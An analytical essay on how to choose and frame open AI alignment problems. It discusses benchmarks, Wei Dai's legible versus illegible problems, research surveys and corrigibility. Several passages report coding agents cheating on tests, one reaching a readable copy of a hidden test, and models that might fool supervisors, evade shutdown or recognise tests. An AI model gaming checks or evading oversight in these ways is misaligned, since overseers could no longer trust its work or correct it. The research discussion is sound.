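As a score becomes easier to improve, what it leaves out matters more. Amodei and colleagues used Goodhart's law, "when a metric is used as a target ..." to explain why a robot might waste bleach. The law applies to researchers as well. Roytburg and Miller note that AI safety researchers often use benchmarks as proxies for normative criteria, and that critics call this "safetywashing". They contrast this practice with work in AI ethics on whose values and interests an objective represents. An entry that fixes the objective in advance gives researchers no reason to ask that question.

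One sign that a measurement has replaced the problem is when a method improves the usual score but fails on a new test of the same property, as happened when Chen's agents optimised a single benchmark. Another is when ordinary gains in capability raise the score as much as safety research does. A repair to the test can also look complete when it is not. Luo and colleagues blocked the route by which an agent had obtained the solution to one software task. When they replayed the recorded run, the agent's old commands no longer worked, but this showed only that one route was closed. A readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere, and one of seven new attempts reached it. They conclude that benchmarks need continual maintenance, including fresh attempts by current agents after every repair.

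People who favour measurable problems can reply that researchers learn what a problem is by trying to measure it, even badly. The history of reward hacking largely supports them. Luo and colleagues had to separate passes that agents got by cheating from passes they got because a check was faulty. In one case of the second kind, an agent wrote all seven requested tests but put them in the wrong file. Gabor and colleagues learned how often hacking occurs when the tests are wrong. Gui noticed cheating while building training tasks and examining what models did on difficult ones, without having set out to study it. Researchers probably could not have drawn these distinctions from the cleaning robot example alone.

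In each case, though, the researchers learned this by reading individual runs. Someone who saw only the latest rates on SWE-bench Pro could easily have concluded that reward hacking was nearly over. The reply is therefore good when researchers examine how a score was achieved, but much weaker when they only try to improve the score.

An entry on reward hacking could now read as follows:

> Coding agents sometimes try to pass tests without doing the work. The problem is to reduce how often they try to cheat on tasks near the limit of their ability. Researchers should use a current agent and real software tasks, after checking that the tests accept different correct solutions. They should count both attempted and successful cheating over several independent runs, and publish the runs with the rule for judging them. They should compare the agent with its earlier version and with a more capable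 agent that has had no special training against cheating. A method succeeds if attempts fall by 90% on tasks and loopholes its developers have never seen, with no fall in the number of honest solutions. This matters because people may come to rely on such agents for work they cannot check. Researchers should replace the tasks once agents can solve nearly all of them honestly.

The nine-tenths figure is arbitrary, and researchers could reasonably argue for another. The sentence about why the result matters is harder to defend, because nobody has shown that an agent that stops cheating on software tests will also be honest about work that people cannot check. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* found that a model's tendency to cheat did not carry over reliably even from one kind of game to another.

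## Choosing what goes on the list when researchers disagree

An author who knows of a hundred open problems but has room for ten needs a rule for choosing among them. People who disagree about how mature alignment is tend to recommend different rules.

### Problems that every camp recognises

Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, reads Kuhn as saying that an approach becomes a paradigm by solving problems that people with other approaches also think are important. He concludes that if alignment has no paradigm yet, researchers should work on problems that every school already finds acute. Kwa named Soares, Hendrycks, Christiano, Jan Leike of Anthropic and interpretability researcher David Bau as examples of people whose opinions one might check.

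Kwa thought Wentworth's advice to spend a lot of effort explaining one's frames was misguided. Schools don't arrive at a paradigm by talking until they all hold some average of their views. Someone gets a result that the others have to admit is impressive, and this shows that there was something right about that person's frames. Researchers should therefore talk to other schools mainly to find out what they want solved, and then use their own frames to solve it. (Kwa later added that one first has to develop frames that can solve something.)

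One of Kuhn's cases supports this. Electricians of the 1740s disagreed about what electricity was, but they all knew about the Leyden jar, a device that stores charge. Benjamin Franklin's theory could explain the jar, and Kuhn thought this was the most effective argument for the theory. It still could not account for every known case of electrical repulsion.

Kwa and Wentworth also disagree less than this suggests. When Wentworth argued with Berg, he suggested looking for questions that are crucial to many different approaches, which is nearly Kwa's rule. They mostly disagree about how much explaining has to come first. Many alignment problems don't look like problems until someone explains them, whereas nobody had to be persuaded that the Leyden jar gave people shocks.

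Kwa's rule is also very demanding. If $P_i$ is the set of problems that camp $i$ considers important, then with five camps the list is

$$P_1\cap P_2\cap P_3\cap P_4\cap P_5 .$$

Consulting another camp can only shorten this list or leave it unchanged. If five camps each independently accepted 70 per cent of the candidates, all five would accept only about 17 per cent ($0.7^5\approx0.17$). Real camps influence one another, so the true share could be quite different, but the author's choice of camps will still matter a lot.

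Even if all the camps recognise a problem, they may not accept the same solution. Thornley and Thorstad both take the shutdown problem seriously, but a result that satisfied Thornley might not satisfy Thorstad. An author who follows Kwa's rule should therefore ask each camp which problems it cares about and what result would change its mind.

A bigger worry is that the rule leaves out any problem that only one camp can see. Such a problem may be confused or unimportant, but it may also be dangerous because so few people understand it.

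### Legible and illegible problems

Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, thinks working on widely understood problems can do harm. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it, and illegible if it is obscure to them or commonly overlooked. He acknowledges that legibility is a matter of degree but uses two categories for simplicity.

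Wei Dai argues that leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system while a problem they understand appears unsolved, but may well deploy it despite a problem they don't understand. Solving a legible problem, meaning one that leaders understand, therefore removes a reason to wait and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. In this respect, such work resembles research that makes AI more capable. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value for preventing an existential catastrophe.

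Solving an illegible problem doesn't bring deployment forward, but leaders who can't see the problem have little reason to adopt the solution. Wei Dai therefore gives the highest priority to making illegible problems legible. Leaders would then wait for a solution before deploying, so he considers making a problem legible "almost as good as solving it".

A small model makes the reasoning easier to check. Let $t_i$ be the year in which problem $i$ appears solved. If leaders wait for every legible problem and ignore the rest, they deploy in year

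$$D=\max_{i\ \text{legible}} t_i .$$

Suppose researchers will solve the only legible problem in year 8 and the only illegible one in year 7. Leaders deploy in year 8, when both are solved. If extra effort solves the legible problem in year 5, leaders deploy then, two years before researchers solve the illegible one. But if someone has made the illegible problem legible by then, leaders wait until year 7.

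Work on a problem can therefore switch from helpful to harmful when the problem becomes legible, if other problems remain illegible. Wei Dai advises researchers to watch for this and be ready to change direction. He also expects problems that leaders can't see to be obscure to researchers and funders. If so, Kwa's rule would tend to exclude the problems that Wei Dai most wants on a list.

Several commenters doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another thought that competition would push leaders to deploy even if someone clearly showed them a 20 per cent chance of catastrophic unsolved problems. In the model, if leaders deploy in year 4 regardless, solving the legible problem in year 5 instead of year 8 does no harm, and solving it by year 4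 removes one danger.

Wei Dai replied to one version of this objection that the argument still holds if "legible" is replaced with "actually likely to gate deployment". That is true, but the argument then covers less research. His examples of problems that hold back a release at most AI companies include a model that says it wants to cause human extinction and one that helps terrorists build bioweapons. Much alignment research is about less glaring faults. One commenter thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would slow down because the written specification of its model's behaviour was poor. If so, improving the specification would make the outcome better without bringing deployment forward.

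The reply also weakens Wei Dai's positive advice. If leaders go ahead despite problems they understand, explaining another problem to them is worth much less than solving it. The value of making a problem legible therefore depends on what leaders do once they understand it, and the argument rests on an assumption about that.

Another commenter objected that if problems become legible gradually, trying to solve a half-understood one is probably a good way to make it clearer. Emergent misalignment fits this objection. A warning that training on insecure code could turn a model against people in general would probably have sounded far-fetched before Betley and colleagues trained a model that behaved this way. A problem may also be easiest to work on once it is legible, because researchers can then demonstrate it in a model and test remedies. Wei Dai compares problems that are equally tractable,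 but in practice legible problems may usually be more tractable.

Wei Dai anticipated the objection, which he associates with Christiano, that legible problems can be prerequisites for illegible ones. On this view, researchers who learn to align current models, for instance by training them on people's judgements of their answers, gain knowledge they will need to align much more capable ones. Dai would dispute the details of this dependence and the promise of existing approaches to more capable systems. He would also ask Christiano whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. Even if such problems exist, the dependence may still be real. If it is, somebody has to do the legible work first, and an entry for the harder problem should name its prerequisites.

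Wentworth came to a similar conclusion for a different reason. He worried less about false confidence than about people solving legible problems in ways that make illegible ones worse. His main example was the same training on human judgements. He was suspicious of arguments that an improvement is bad because of how other people will react to it. Wei Dai replied that the usual case against capabilities research has that form too. Wentworth thought that case relied much less on other people's reactions, since capabilities researchers directly build something dangerous.

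One commenter thought the real disagreement was over whether problems will become obvious to everyone as AI systems improve. Many empirical researchers expect they will, so they try to have solutions ready in time. Wei Dai doubts this will happen with certain philosophical problems. A list can't settle the disagreement, but its author can record who understands each problem now, so that later readers can check whether more people came to understand it on their own.

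### A list of illegible problems

Wei Dai wrote *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) after many readers asked for examples. He worries, for example, that AI systems will manipulate people, intentionally or not, and that people's values will change for the worse when AI gives them power over space colonies or vast virtual worlds. He also thinks human morality may often come from status games, with frightening results. Some of his problems have become more legible over the years, but others remain obscure to many important groups.

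Wei Dai's list mostly consists of short labels that point to his older writing. This suits readers who want to trace his thinking, but newcomers would still need to know what a solution would look like. He felt some hopelessness about making all these problems legible to the people who matter, even with the greatest plausible effort. He hopes, among other things, that future AI advisers will understand the problems, but they would have to be good at philosophy, and he thinks this requirement is itself still largely illegible.

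A commenter on the first post supported publishing lists of neglected problems but suspected that many of the entries were neglected for good reason. He asked which of Wei Dai's philosophical problems had to be solved before people built a corrigible AGI. Wei Dai referred him to the worry about morality. The commenter conceded that someone must decide when and how to correct a corrigible system, and that public pressure might replace right answers with wrong ones, but he thought this difficulty was probably more tractable than Wei Dai assumed. His question is a good one for any entry of this kind, because an author who can't explain why a problem must be solved before AGI has a weak case for listing it now.

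Benson-Tilsen is even more sceptical about lists. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), he argues that the most important problems tend to be illegible, and that the field has failed to state its problems well or to choose between them. As a result, he writes, "there's no list" that newcomers can read to learn what the problems are. He wants them to propose complete designs for a safe and useful AGI, work out why each one fails, and draw general lessons about what any design would need.

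He openly offers no evidence for this advice, though he has worked on the problem for about a decade. His objection applies best to lists that readers treat as complete. In the discussion below the post, he named "what are values" as a basic question that researchers have barely addressed, and someone could write a formulation entry for it. Largely agreeing with Wei Dai, he also said that very good work on making AI risks legible might now be significantly more important than alignment research itself, because it could help slow the development of more capable systems.

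### What a survey can show

An author who trusts neither consensus nor their own judgement might count who works on each problem. The most convenient source is Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), which matches research agendas to thirteen problems. The reviewers took the problems from Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) and call them "noncanonical" because they represent one view of the field.

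The problems matched to the most agendas are goals that generalise wrongly in unfamiliar situations (29), the risk that a superintelligence fools its human supervisors (26), and the difficulty of specifying values (24). Together these make up 79 of the 128 matches, while corrigibility has only 6. These counts don't show that corrigibility is neglected or that values are well covered.

According to Shallow Review's *Methodology*, each match is the reviewers' best guess about which problems an agenda would affect if it succeeded. The 24 agendas matched to values include sparse dictionary learning, which might eventually help someone specify values, though its researchers aren't working on that. Similarly, the 6 matched to corrigibility include work on tiling agents and a proposal to align AI with human practices and institutions.

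An agenda also counts once however many people work on it. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that 100 to 200 people are reverse-engineering neural networks and that 3 are pursuing the learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical theory of agents. Each agenda adds one to the count for goals that generalise wrongly. The review estimates that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment, the repeated adjustment of models' outputs that most developers rely on, but assigns it none of the thirteen problems. It also assigns none to lie detectors, although they would help supervisors whom a model is trying to fool.

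The only zero is for the problem that any plan sufficient to prevent an AI catastrophe may be too complex for people to understand. Of the explanations Zarncke gave for the empty cells in his own table, a mistake seems the most likely here, because people are working on this problem, though their approach may not work. Dalrymple had proposed that people check a formal description of the world and a specification of what the plan must achieve, both of which should be much simpler than the plan. Software would then prove that the plan meets the specification. The reviewers cover this approach as Guaranteed-Safe AI, estimate that 10 to 100 people work on it, and match it to five other problems but not to this one.

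Some counts are low because of the survey's scope. For example, only 3 agendas address the problem that someone else might deploy an unsafe superintelligence first. Dalrymple's own answer was to limit computing power almost worldwide and monitor compliance, but the reviewers leave out policy research. A commenter on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) said his work on collective intelligence was directly aimed at this problem but "not really 'technical AI safety'", so a count limited to technical work would miss it.

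The survey can't easily show trends either. The reviewers say their categories are specific to one year. In the first edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, Gavin Leech wrote that the active agendas had "changed completely" in the five years since he entered the field. When categories change this fast, it is hard to tell whether researchers have dropped a problem or only renamed it.

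The survey is more useful for finding out who might object to an entry, which critiques already exist, and whether an idea that seems new has a history. It is also a reasonable guard against forgetting a whole area, because the reviewers asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best. But the reviewers admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", so a problem that nobody can yet write a paper about will probably be missing.

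### Where the field ends

People decide what belongs to a field before they count anything in it, and the work people were already doing helped set the boundary for the first edition. Leech had wanted that edition to cover only alignment, but people pointed out that this would exclude most of the work, including tests of models and the less ambitious kinds of interpretability, so he widened the subject to technical AGI safety.

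In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that AI safety researchers work with a narrower idea of their field than the one many of them state. If asked, many would probably agree that AI safety is research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. In practice, researchers and organisations often restrict it to catastrophes that future systems might cause, or treat it as a branch of safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini use "manifest concept" for the idea people think they apply and "operative concept" for the idea that actually guides them.

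The two restrictions exclude different research. If only future catastrophes count, then bias, misinformation and loss of privacy become marginal, although they are clearly harms. If only engineering counts, work on those harms can stay, but theoretical and philosophical research is excluded. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's examples of excluded work include research on why capable agents might seek power, conceptual work on alignment, and a paper by Thornley. It would also be hard to justify an entry on corrigibility in a list limited to engineering, since so much of the progress on it has come from theorems and counterexamples.

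The evidence for the narrower concept, mainly definitions, mission statements and influential papers, shows that the restrictions are common but not how many researchers accept them. The philosophers make a stronger case that boundaries have consequences. A field's boundary affects what its members read, whom they work with, how they judge research, and whom policymakers consult as experts. Even a serious harm outside the boundary is therefore unlikely to get on the field's lists.

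Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI safety to cover all research aimed at reducing harm from AI, with each project judged on its merits. A list of alignment problems can reasonably be narrower, because alignment is only one part of safety and a list of every harm would be too long to guide anyone. But its author should say where the boundary is and why. Even the broad definition leaves out some questions, such as whether anyone has the right to use AI to govern others. That is a question about legitimacy, and reducing harm would not settle it.

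### A short list, as an illustration

The four entries below illustrate how an author might apply the points above. They are not meant to be the most important problems in alignment, and other authors could reasonably choose four different ones. The list is limited to alignment, for both current models and much more capable ones.

| Entry | Kind | Assumptions | Who accepts them | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
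| Reduce how often coding agents try to cheat on tasks near the limit of their ability | Puzzle | The tests accept correct solutions, and less cheating on software means more honest work elsewhere | Experimenters can check the first; the second is still in dispute | April 2027, or once agents solve nearly all the tasks honestly |
| Find alignment methods that keep working, unchanged, on more capable models | Puzzle | Results from one step up in capability reveal something about the next | Christiano's incremental approach relies on this; people who think superintelligence is different in kind doubt it | October 2027, or after tests on two new generations of models |
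| Define what it means for an agent to accept correction, including for the machinery it builds | Formulation | An agent may do better by its own standards if nobody can stop it, and may not care enough about what people want | Soares and Thornley broadly do; Thorstad doubts that such agents are likely | October 2028, or once someone tests an agent that could really evade shutdown |
| Define what would make an AI system good at philosophy, and how people could tell | Formulation | The problem can't wait until after AGI, and philosophical skill is partly separate from general capability | Wei Dai considers the problem urgent; commenters question both assumptions | October 2027, or once someone proposes a usable measure |

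The list includes cheating because developers already have to deal with it and researchers know how to measure it. Wei Dai's argument gives some reason for caution, since leaders might deploy agents sooner if the agents stopped cheating on tests. This reason is stronger if cheating is delaying deployment, so reviewers in 2027 should check whether it has visibly done so.

The entry on new generations of models comes closest to satisfying Kwa's rule. Christiano's supporters and critics disagree about whether current results carry over, and both should be able to learn something from a direct test. If a method developed on an older model closes a share $c_{\text{old}}$ of the gap between that model's untreated behaviour and perfect behaviour, and a share $c_{\text{new}}$ of the same gap on a newer model, the share of its effect that it keeps is

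$$r=\frac{c_{\text{new}}}{c_{\text{old}}} .$$

Suppose a method cuts misaligned answers from 20 to 4 per cent on the older model, and from 10 to 6 per cent on the newer one. It removes 80 per cent of the misaligned answers on the first and 40 per cent on the second, so $r$ is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. A method could count as successful if it kept at least nine tenths of its effect over two new generations, though that threshold is arbitrary. If the newer model almost never misbehaves without the method, there are too few misaligned answers for $r$ to be reliable, and researchers would need harder tests. $r$ could also be misleadingly high if a model has learned to recognise the tests.

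Corrigibility is on the list because researchers have defined it precisely enough to find where each definition fails. The low count in the survey did not affect the choice.

Kwa's rule would probably exclude the entry on philosophy, but it belongs there because a list of only the problems that everyone recognises would leave out Wei Dai's. It is the least developed of the four entries. A definition of philosophical ability should correctly assess a model that explains philosophical theories fluently but never notices a confused question, one that persuades people of a false conclusion, and one that is right when its judges are wrong. A commenter on Wei Dai's list wondered whether AI systems could improve at philosophy relative to their other abilities, because the necessary skills, such as reasoning precisely and turning confusion into useful questions, are central to general capability.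 Partial progress would therefore include a test on which more capable models don't automatically do better, or a good argument that no such test is possible.

In a discussion with a reader, Wei Dai also suggested that it might do more good to convince decision-makers that there are probably serious problems they can't see than to explain the problems one at a time. A published version of this list should therefore warn readers that solving all four problems would not make a superintelligent system safe to deploy. If leaders begin to delay releases because their models are bad at philosophy, Wei Dai's argument would favour replacing the philosophy problem on the list with a less legible one, even if nobody has solved the philosophy problem.
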